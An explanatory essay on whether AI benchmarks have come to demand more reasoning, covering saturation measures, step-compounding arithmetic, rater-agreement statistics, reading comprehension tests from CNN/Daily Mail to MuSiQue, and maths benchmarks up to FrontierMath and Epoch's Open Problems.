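# Whether AI Benchmarks Demand More Reasoning Than They Used To

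## What it means for a benchmark to demand more reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. In the simplest case, a model answers every item once, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Much of what people believe about the pace of AI progress comes from watching these scores rise, but what a rise shows depends on what the benchmark tests. A rise from 40% to 60% on a quiz of historical dates is evidence of something different from the same rise on a set of geometry proofs.

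Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between the top models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart reliably and are near the highest the test seems to allow. If the top scores are bunched well below that limit, the paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

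Their index of saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error. To keep a few very large tests from dominating the comparison, the formula treats a test of n items as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 10,000 items, the formula counts only 100 items. The standard error of the gap is then about 4 points, R is about 0.5 and the index is about 0.78, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined show high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the adjustment for test size. When they used the full number of items instead, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation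 band.

Saturation can be good news, since models may have mastered the task. But a saturated test no longer ranks new models, and developers stop reporting it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Developers may also drop a test because of its cost or because the result is unflattering. Recent reports on frontier models favour replacements that are harder almost by design, but harder tests don't necessarily demand more reasoning.

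### Difficulty and reasoning demand

Difficulty is how often solvers of a given ability fail an item, whatever the reason. Reasoning demand is how much inference an item requires of a solver who already knows the needed facts. Two invented items show how much an item's difficulty can differ from its reasoning demand.

The first item is the question "Who was the cook aboard the whaler *Margaret Ross* when she left Dundee in 1874?" It takes one step, because the solver either knows the name or does not. The second item is a problem about how many marbles the last of nine children has. Ada has five, Ben has twice as many as Ada, Cleo has three fewer than Ben, and each of the other six has a number that depends on the child before. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic knows enough to solve it, but the solution takes eight steps.

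Suppose 30% of models correctly answer a question about a ship's crew, and 30% solve an eight-step arithmetic puzzle about marbles. The two items are equally difficult, and a benchmark made of either kind would produce the same score. Printing the crew list above the ship question would make it trivial, but no added fact would help with the puzzle, which already contains everything needed to solve it. A test maker could therefore make a benchmark harder every year by choosing more obscure ships, without adding any inferences. An item can also be easy and still require many steps, as the marble puzzle would be for a model that rarely makes arithmetic errors.

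Counting steps is a convenient way to measure how much reasoning an item demands, but it leaves out planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning (deciding which steps to take, in what order) from execution (carrying them out). The marble puzzle is nearly all execution when its clues are in order. If someone shuffles the clues, the solver must first work out where to begin, so the item demands more reasoning even though it still has the same eight calculations.

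### Why the number of steps matters

If a solver succeeds at each step with probability p, and an item requires n steps in a row, the solver gets the item right with probability pⁿ. Small differences in p then grow into large differences in score.

| Steps | Success at p = 0.90 | Success at p = 0.95 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 18 |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 25 |
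| 20 | 12% | 36% | 24 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.6 |

If one solver gets each step right 90% of the time and another 95%, with independent errors, their success rates differ by 5 points on a one-step task and about 25 points on a ten-step task that requires every step to be right. The gap peaks at about thirteen steps and then shrinks, because both solvers fail nearly every very long task.

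Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, uses this arithmetic to argue that tests built from chained steps have higher discrimination, meaning that scores on them climb more steeply as ability rises. He is right that they climb more steeply, but chaining explains only part of the effect. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 changes a model's odds on a single step from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. The usual statistical models of test scores assume that the same gain in ability multiplies the odds on any one-step item by the same factor. Under that assumption, success on a harder one-step item that the model now gets right 41% of the time would rise to 59%, a gain of 18 points. Most of the jump from 5 points to 25 therefore comes from moving the test away from its ceiling, which questions about obscure facts could also do, and chaining adds the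 rest.

Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the task length at which a solver succeeds half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p). This is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99, so gains that look tiny on short questions can multiply that length.

All this assumes that the chance of success at each step doesn't depend on earlier steps, and that the solver never corrects its errors. A solver with p = 0.90 that catches and corrects half of its errors effectively has p = 0.95, which raises its chance of success on ten steps from 35% to 60%.

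Experiments show that a model's chance of getting a step right can depend on its earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on. The planted errors did not have this effect on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a similar result in software work, from a test in which models fixed a series of bugs in the same code. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs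 when each one began from a correct copy, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

Evidence from whole tasks is harder to interpret. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that AI agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He withdrew this proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

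But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.99 per step, half have p = 0.80, and every task follows the formula exactly. Average success is 51% at ten steps and 41% at twenty, whereas a single p for all tasks would give 26% at twenty, the square of 51%. By twenty steps, almost all the successes come from the easy tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point and uses repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. For five frontier models in an older release of data, the result counts against a falling failure rate, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer release, the result depends on how the human times were obtained. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, seems right to call independent compounding "a useful null model, not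 an empirically confirmed law".

### Three ways to measure reasoning demand

The most direct way to measure how much reasoning a benchmark demands is to have people read its items and label them, for instance as needing one step or several. But the labels describe the steps the rater has in mind. If the answer was in a model's training data, the model may recall it without taking those steps.

Codes are also of little use unless independent raters assign the same ones. Raw agreement overstates reliability, because two raters who both favour one code will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula as (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters code 200 items. One marks 140 of them (70%) as multistep and the other 150 (75%), and they agree on 160,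 or 80%. By chance, both would choose "multistep" on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of items and "single-step" on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, for an expected agreement of 60%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.5, so the raters achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This counts as moderate on a common scale, though its inventors offered no evidence for the cut-offs.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly all the items deserve the same code. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* attributes this to kappa's reliance on the raters' overall rates. If both raters mark 95% of items as multistep and agree on 90%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa falls just below zero. Low kappa on a test made up almost entirely of puzzles may therefore be weak evidence that the raters are unreliable.

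A second method is to time people as they work. Times are easy to compare across very different tasks, but they depend on who does the work. Lewis gives an example from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. On tasks that came from maintaining METR's code, its own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had recruited for timing. Most of that difference presumably reflects familiarity with the code, and the tasks required the same inferences from both groups.

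The remaining method tests the same model with and without a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. An item that the model answers much better with a chain of thought presumably needs reasoning, but a chain of thought also helps with plain recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three models and gave them short factual questions, at least 90% of which took a single step. All three models did better with reasoning on. Replacing the reasoning of one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length still raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, compared with no reasoning. Real reasoning raised accuracy further, largely because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer.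 *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise found that reasoning let models recover 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly.

So a gap between the two conditions can appear on an item like the one about the ship's cook. Gekhman and colleagues also compared the gap with the labels in one question set. Questions labeled as multistep or as requiring reasoning did not show a larger gap than the others. There were few such questions, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the labels and the gap may not measure the same thing.

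### Three routes to higher demand

The tests in use can come to demand more reasoning when a new test requires longer chains of inference than the one it replaces. Raters have to compare the items of the two tests to establish this. A lower score on the new test is not enough, because questions about more obscure facts would also lower it.

Demand can also rise without any individual test changing, if the mix of tests shifts toward reasoning. If three tests in a collection of ten are heavy on reasoning, and researchers add ten more of which eight are, the share rises from 30% to 55%. Lewis describes this sort of change from 2024 onwards, when a wave of new benchmarks dealt mostly with maths, coding and multistep reasoning. Evidence for such a shift has to come from counting which tests people use, and when.

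Filtering can also change how much reasoning a benchmark demands, though less visibly. Test makers try candidate items on current models and discard the ones the models solve. If they start with 500 factual questions and 500 puzzles, and the filtering model solves 400 of the factual questions and 200 of the puzzles, then 100 factual questions and 300 puzzles remain. The share of puzzles has risen from half to three quarters without anyone writing a new item. If the model had instead solved 200 of the factual questions and 400 of the puzzles, the share of puzzles would have fallen to a quarter. Filtering ensures that the remaining items are hard for the filtering model, but whether they demand more reasoning depends on what that model was bad at.

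Trend lines for AI progress combine scores from older and newer tests. If the newer tests reward multi-step reasoning more, a model trained to reason at length can appear to improve unusually fast even when its other abilities have grown at the old pace. This possibility is central to a dispute over whether progress sped up in 2024.

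## Reading comprehension tests, 2015 to 2022

A reading comprehension test consists of a passage and questions about it. Between 2015 and 2022, researchers released a series of these tests, often claiming that a new test required more reasoning than its predecessors. To support the claim, they labeled samples of questions by hand according to what each one required, so their papers are an early record of how much reasoning the tests demanded.

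The models in those papers are very old, so their scores show how hard the tests were at release but little about current models. Researchers still use two of the later tests, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, to try out new methods. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) evaluates one system on both, and *KGCaRe* (2026) compares several approaches on a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions.

### The categories

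Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, devised the categories that later papers adapted. The test they examined has about 1.4 million questions, which DeepMind researchers built in 2015 from news articles and their bullet-point summaries. Each question is a bullet point with one name missing, and the solver has to find the name in the article. The DeepMind researchers replaced the names with numbered markers to stop solvers from using general knowledge to answer.

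Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, revised the categories for a new test on news articles, and Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, used nearly the same ones for a test made from school exams. Both papers list them in ascending order of difficulty. The examples here are from NewsQA:

- Word matching: the question repeats the words around the answer. "When were the findings published?" goes with a sentence stating that the research findings "were published Thursday".
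- Paraphrasing: a single sentence gives the answer in other words. The question asks who the struggle in Rwanda is between, and the article describes a struggle that "pits" ethnic Tutsis against ethnic Hutu.
- Single-sentence reasoning, which Trischler and colleagues call inference: the solver has to fill a gap. The question is "Who drew inspiration from presidents?", and the article reports only that a man named Rudy Ruiz thinks presidents' lives can make them role models for students.
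- Multi-sentence reasoning, or synthesis: the solver has to combine sentences. The question asks where a certain teenager is from. One sentence gives the home town of a 17-year-old student without her name, and the name comes in the next.

A fifth category covers questions with no answer, or no single answer, in the passage. One asks whose mother is moving to the White House. The article reports that Barack Obama's mother-in-law will move in but never mentions Michelle Obama. Anyone who knows the name of Obama's wife can answer the question, so a more lenient rater might have coded it as inference.

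### What the raters found

Chen and colleagues labeled 100 CNN questions themselves and found that only two required more than one sentence to answer. Another 25 were ambiguous, very hard even for people, or spoiled by errors in the name markers. Those 25 put the realistic ceiling at around 75%, and their own neural network already scored 73.6% on the full CNN test. They concluded that the test required much less reasoning than its builders had suggested.

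Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs for *SQuAD*, each answered by a stretch of text from the paragraph. The researchers labeled 192 of these questions, allowing several labels per question, and marked 13.6% as requiring multiple sentences. Some of these need very little reasoning. In one example, a sentence names a museum's theatre galleries and the next begins "They hold", so the solver only has to work out what "they" refers to. The best model in the paper scored 51.0% on F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, while humans scored 86.8%.

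By November 2016 the best published model had already reached 77.8% on SQuAD, close to the 80.7% that Trischler and colleagues measured for humans with a different method. They offered NewsQA as a harder alternative. Its question writers saw only an article's headline and summary points, so they could not reword a sentence from the text. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full article. Humans scored 69.4% F1 on NewsQA and the models about 50%.

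RACE took its questions from English exams that teachers wrote for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. The four answer options need not use any words from the passage. Some questions ask for the passage's best title or its writer's attitude, which the researchers had not seen in any earlier large test. The best model answered 44.1% of questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. The researchers put the human ceiling at 94.5%, the share of questions they judged valid.

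Lai and colleagues then combined their own labels with the earlier ones in a single table. Here it is with the sample sizes and raters added (shares in %):

| Test | Questions labeled | Raters | Word matching | Para-phrasing | Single-sentence reasoning | Multi-sentence reasoning | Ambiguous or insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100 | Chen and colleagues | 13.0 | 41.0 | 19.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 |
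| SQuAD | 1,000 | Trischler and colleagues | 39.8 | 34.3 | 8.6 | 11.9 | 5.4 |
| NewsQA | 1,000 | Trischler and colleagues | 32.7 | 27.0 | 13.2 | 20.7 | 6.4 |
| RACE, middle school | 250 | Two crowdworkers per question | 29.4 | 14.8 | 31.3 | 22.6 | 1.8 |
| RACE, high school | 250 | Two crowdworkers per question | 11.3 | 20.6 | 34.1 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| RACE, combined | 500 | Two crowdworkers per question | 15.8 | 19.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 5.8 |

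The two reasoning categories together account for 21% of CNN questions, 20.5% of SQuAD, 33.9% of NewsQA and 59.2% of RACE. The measured share nearly tripled between 2015 and 2017, but the raters did not all apply the same rules. When a question fitted several categories, Chen and colleagues chose the easiest, while Trischler and colleagues chose the hardest. A question that repeats the article's words but also needs a second sentence would therefore count as word matching in the CNN row and as multi-sentence reasoning in the SQuAD row. This may explain part of the difference in multi-sentence reasoning between CNN (2%) and SQuAD (11.9%). The CNN figure is also based on only two questions in a sample of 100, so the true share could plausibly be as high as 7%.

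The comparison of SQuAD with NewsQA is the most reliable in the table, because the same people labeled both tests under one rule. The 13.4-point gap in the share of reasoning questions is nearly seven times its standard error of about 2 points, too large to be explained by sampling error. Rater bias might explain some of it, since the raters had built NewsQA to be the harder test and could easily tell its CNN stories from SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs.

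The jump from NewsQA to RACE is less certain. Lai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer each question as well as label it, and the workers got only about 70% of the high-school questions right. A worker who misunderstood a question is a poor judge of the reasoning it requires. Each question had two raters, but the paper does not report how often they agreed.

Trischler and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on raters. A simple program gave each sentence in a passage points for the words it shared with the question, with more points for rarer words, and picked the sentence with the highest total. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD questions and 35.4% of NewsQA questions. NewsQA articles are longer, which makes the search harder, but the program still did much better on SQuAD after the researchers joined SQuAD passages to reach a similar length.

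This supports the claim that NewsQA requires more than matching words, though the extra requirement could be recognising paraphrases rather than reasoning. It also shows a weakness in the labels, because raters coded only 39.8% of SQuAD questions as word matching, but counting shared words led to the right sentence for about twice as many. For many questions that raters placed in a harder category, this crude method could greatly narrow the search for the answer, though the solver would still have to pick it out of the sentence.

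The labels predicted a model's mistakes better on some tests than on others. On the CNN sample, Chen and colleagues' network solved all 13 word-matching questions, 39 of the 41 paraphrases and 17 of the 19 single-sentence inferences. A model tested on NewsQA also did worse on inference and synthesis. But on RACE, the same kind of network as in the CNN study did no better on word matching than on reasoning. It scored only 43.3% overall, so it may have been too weak for the categories to matter. The crowdworkers' labels may also have been unreliable.

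### How far raters agree

*Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Kido and colleagues, 2017) replaced the four broad categories with 13 skills, such as following cause and effect, working out what a pronoun refers to, and using general knowledge. Four annotators labeled questions from six tests, including SQuAD and NewsQA. They saw the passage, the question and the answer together, picked out the sentences needed to answer the question, and listed the skills it required.

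Sugawara and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the number of skills needed to answer it, and found that this correlated only weakly with how hard the text was to read. In one of their examples, from a test built on children's stories, Sara wants to play on a baseball team. Her father gives her a bat, and they go to the park to practice. To explain why she was practicing, the solver must link her wish to the trip, identify "they" as Sara and her father, and understand which team the answer means. A SQuAD question about baptism in the Methodist Church comes from a text for adults, but it repeats most of a single sentence from that text. A test maker could therefore choose harder texts without requiring more reasoning.

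The annotators already had the answer, so their labels don't account for the work of finding the relevant sentences, as the authors acknowledge. That search may be a large part of the task in a CNN article of about 32 sentences.

In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) measured how often raters agree on the knowledge and reasoning that school science questions require. The questions came from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a different test from the later ARC-AGI puzzles. At least three of ten annotators labeled each of 192 questions for the knowledge it required, such as definitions or basic facts, and for the reasoning, such as comparison or "multihop" reasoning from two or more separate facts. They could give several labels in order of importance, but the agreement figures use only the first.

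For knowledge, Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.342, and the raters were unanimous on 64 questions. For reasoning, they were unanimous on only 27, and Boratko and colleagues report a kappa of −0.683, which they interpret as no agreement beyond chance. That value must be an error, because Fleiss' kappa cannot fall below −0.5 with three raters per question, and the limit is closer to zero with more raters.

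The paper's own counts allow a rough correction. On 138 of the 192 questions, a majority of raters chose the same first reasoning label, and on 27 of those the choice was unanimous. If every question had exactly three raters, all pairs of raters agreed on the 27 unanimous questions and one pair in three agreed on the other 111. The observed agreement is therefore (27 + 111/3)/192, or 33.3%. The frequencies of the consensus labels imply about 18.6% agreement by chance, so kappa is (0.333 − 0.186)/(1 − 0.186), or about 0.18. The same calculation for the knowledge labels gives 0.34, which matches the published figure. The raters probably agreed on reasoning only a little more often than they would have by chance.

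The raters had particular trouble agreeing on which questions required multihop reasoning. At least one rater used this label on 45 questions, but a majority made it their first choice on only six, and the raters were never unanimous.

Some of this disagreement is hard to avoid, because the reasoning a question requires depends on which facts the solver has. Boratko and colleagues give the example of a question asking how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. A solver who finds the statement that trees change solar energy into chemical energy only has to match words, while one who finds that plants do this, and separately that trees are plants, has to combine two facts. The researchers tried to reduce the problem by telling raters to imagine an ideal source of knowledge and by showing them search results, but an ideal source could contain either version. Defining reasoning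 demand as the inference required of someone who already has the needed facts has the same problem, because it doesn't specify which facts those are.

### Questions built to need two documents

Test makers would rely less on raters if they could build the reasoning steps into the questions. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) tried this in *HotpotQA*, with 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. They showed crowdworkers several articles at once, asked them to write questions that required more than one article, and recorded which sentences supported each answer.

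About 80% of the questions are "bridge" questions, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), and the rest compare two things. An invented example of a bridge question is "In which town was the architect of the Harrow Lane Library born?" The solver has to find the architect's name in one article, then use it to find the birthplace in another. In one version of the test, the solver receives ten passages, two of which contain the necessary facts.

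This design did not guarantee that a question needed two steps. Min and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, and Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that a solver could answer many HotpotQA questions without combining the documents.

In the library question, for example, if only one of the ten passages mentions an architect's birthplace, a model can answer correctly by looking for an architect and a town, without reading about the library. The question is worded as two steps, but the passages let a model answer it in one. Someone writing the question with both articles in view could easily miss this.

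In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) responded by combining simple questions into harder ones. They began with a large pool of questions that each take a single step, or "hop", and joined two when the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. They repeated this to build chains of up to four hops, some of them branching. *ConRAG* (2026) gives the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which joins a question about where he died to one about that place's currency.

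Joined questions can still allow shortcuts, so Trivedi and colleagues kept a combination only if each part after the first required the answer to the part before. A combination would have failed this check if its second part had been "What currency is used in the city where the Belfast Agreement was signed?", because a solver could answer that without knowing anything about Giles. They also added misleading paragraphs to the relevant ones, for a total of 20 per question. When the text mentions several currencies, a solver is less likely to succeed by looking for any currency.

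The resulting test, MuSiQue, has about 25,000 questions, and the gap between humans and models was three times as large as on earlier tests of this kind. A model limited to a single hop scored 30 F1 points lower than on those tests. This drop is good evidence that the construction removed many shortcuts, but it does not measure how many. The larger gap suggests that MuSiQue was harder for models in general, which would also lower the single-hop model's score.

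MuSiQue's check specifically removed questions whose parts did not depend on one another. This gave it a better chance of raising reasoning demand along with difficulty than a filter that discards whatever current models get right. Because of how the questions were built, the number of intended steps, or hops, is also known. Among the 2,417 answerable questions in the set that researchers commonly use for evaluation, 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the known hop counts to select equal numbers of two-, three- and four-hop questions for training.

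### The intended solution and the one a model uses

Hop counts and hand labels both describe an intended solution, but a model may take a shorter one. A careful rater would label the library question as multi-sentence reasoning, and a second rater would probably agree, even if a model could answer it by finding the only town in the text. High agreement between raters would not reveal this problem, because both would have the intended solution in mind. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) acknowledges that it is hard to determine whether a question requires the reasoning skills on its own list.

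The rising share of reasoning questions from SQuAD to NewsQA to RACE is therefore better evidence of what test makers wanted than of what models had to do. To test whether a step is necessary, researchers have to remove it, for example by giving a solver only one of the two documents or by using a model that cannot combine them, and count how many questions the solver still gets right. Even then, the result holds only for solvers with similar knowledge. CNN/Daily Mail hid the names in its articles, but HotpotQA and MuSiQue use real names and facts from Wikipedia, so a model that has already learned where Billy Giles died can skip the first hop.

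## Mathematics tests, from school problems to research problems

A newly written mathematics problem is harder to answer by a shortcut than the question about Billy Giles, because no document contains its answer. Mathematics also looks like the clearest case of benchmarks demanding more reasoning over time. In 2019 researchers tested models on school exercises, and by 2026 they were using problems that no mathematician had solved.

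### From school exercises to unsolved problems

*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset. A program generates the questions, which are based on a national school curriculum up to age 16, with some further topics. They cover arithmetic, algebra, probability and some calculus, but no geometry. In one, the solver must find r, given that −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372. The program can also chain questions, so the solver must find a number in one part and use it in the next. The researchers trained their models on two million examples of each question type, which gave the models ample opportunity to learn patterns specific to that type.

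*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a test that makes it harder to rely on such patterns. OpenAI paid people to write its 8,500 math word problems and told them not to reuse settings or templates. By the paper's count, the problems take two to eight steps. They need less mathematics than DeepMind's questions, because no GSM8K problem goes beyond early algebra, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. But the solver has to work out from a short story which calculations to do.

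MATH, introduced the same year in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which gives students three hours for 15 questions, are at level 5. AI developers also use recent AIME exams as a separate test.

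A MATH problem can be short. One asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. There is one way to choose two yellows and six ways to choose two different colours, for a total of seven. The arithmetic is easy once the solver thinks to split the choices into those two cases. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students an hour for 20 problems, an average of three minutes per problem, and the students solved between 8 and 18. One of the two top scorers had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and missed two problems because of arithmetic mistakes.

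Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath in 2024 with unpublished problems from expert mathematicians. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, contains research-level problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

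Epoch's newest set, Open Problems (2026), contains only questions without a known answer. To meet the minimum standard in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem must have been posed at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Checking such a grid takes only simple arithmetic, but nobody had found one. Epoch roughly guesses that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution.

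### How quickly models caught up

Most of the later scores in the table below come from Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. PC Gamer's *A new math benchmark just dropped* quotes Epoch's launch figure for FrontierMath. The early Tier 4 score comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported the final Tier 4 score and Epoch's verdict that the tier was saturated.

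| Test | Source of problems | Steps or human time | Early score | Later score | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Dataset (2019) | A program | No count given | 76% | Over 90% (GPT-4) | 2020 to 2023 |
| GSM8K (2021) | Paid writers | 2 to 8 steps | 20.6% (a small GPT-3 model) | 92% (GPT-4) | 2023 |
| MATH (2021) | School competitions | 3 minutes each in a human trial | 6.9% | 94.8% (o1) | 2024 |
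| FrontierMath (2024) | Mathematicians | Hours to days | Under 2% | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | Not at that score |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) | Mathematicians | Hours to days | 6.3% (o4-mini) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 |
| Open Problems (2026) | Unsolved research questions | Often a decade or more | No percentages | No percentages | Not saturated |

The first row gives a range because the date depends on the kind of model. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that large models could already solve the vast majority of DeepMind's questions, citing work from 2020. Skuse puts saturation in 2023, when general-purpose models passed 90%. He also gives an early score of roughly 35%, but this seems to come from a different experiment. Saxton and colleagues tried their best model on 40 questions from British school exams, and it answered 14 correctly, or 35%. On the dataset itself, it scored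 76%, but 50% on questions that went beyond its training, such as those with larger numbers.

Low early scores did not reliably predict how long a test would remain difficult. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from the models of 2021 and estimated that 80% on GSM8K would require a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80% with small models. Training on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a second model to judge its answers raised the score above 80%. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that even 40% would require about 10³⁵ parameters.

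The change was mostly in how developers trained and used models. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, recalls that some mathematics tests saturated as soon as o1, one of the first reasoning models, came out. This suggests that long reasoning raised scores on those tests, but does not prove it, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in more than one way.

Some of the rise on Tier 4 may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Faulty problems can make models look worse than they are. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had been giving the right answer to a public problem from the easier tiers that Epoch had misstated. Epoch scores models only on the problems it keeps private, and the Tier 4 score rose about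 91 points, from an early 6.3% (three of 48) to 97.6% (40 of 41). Even if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had hidden correct answers, they would explain at most about 40 points of that rise. QbitAI gives the launch score as about 5%, which does not change this conclusion.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs. It solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI could not see (25%) and three of the 28 it could (11%). The sample is small, but there is no sign that access inflated GPT-5 Pro's score. These results can't show whether access inflated GPT-6 Astra's score.

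Epoch AI's *Open Problems* has no percentage score, since Epoch retires a problem once someone solves it. Deciding who solved a problem can also be difficult. Epoch provisionally credits AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Anthropic's Claude found in August 2026. For another problem, about the Mathieu group M23, one of the solvers said that the boundary between the human and AI reasoning was unclear. Epoch first marked that problem as solved by humans, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was essential but did not work alone.

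### A school problem and a research problem

Comparing a GSM8K problem with a FrontierMath problem shows how mathematics tests have become more demanding. In the GSM8K problem, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn?

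1. This morning's milk was 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
2. The total was 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
3. She sold 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
4. She earned 176 × $3.50 = $616.

The FrontierMath problem is one of the samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*. It defines a sequence that begins 0, 1, 2, 3. Each later term is a fixed combination of the four before it, with multipliers as large as 427,761,277,677. The solver has to find the smallest prime p that leaves remainder 4 on division by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers. In this number system, two whole numbers are close together if a high power of p divides their difference. In outline, Epoch's solution goes as follows:

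1. Write the nth term as a combination of the nth powers of four numbers, the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients come from the multipliers.
2. Treat the roots as p-adic quantities, and show that the sequence extends continuously if each root leaves remainder 1 on division by p. The extension uses a logarithm that converges in this case.
3. Multiply the roots. Their product, −370,639,957, must also leave remainder 1, so p divides 370,639,958. Of its prime factors (2, 13, 1,453 and 9,811), only the last two leave remainder 4 on division by 7.
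4. Add the roots. Their sum, 198,130,309,625, must leave remainder 4, so p divides 198,130,309,621, which is 37 × 673 × 811 × 9,811. Only 9,811 is on both lists.
5. Check that 9,811 works. On division by 9,811, the polynomial has the same remainders as (x − 1)⁴, so all four roots meet the condition.
6. Rule out any smaller prime for which the roots do not meet the condition.

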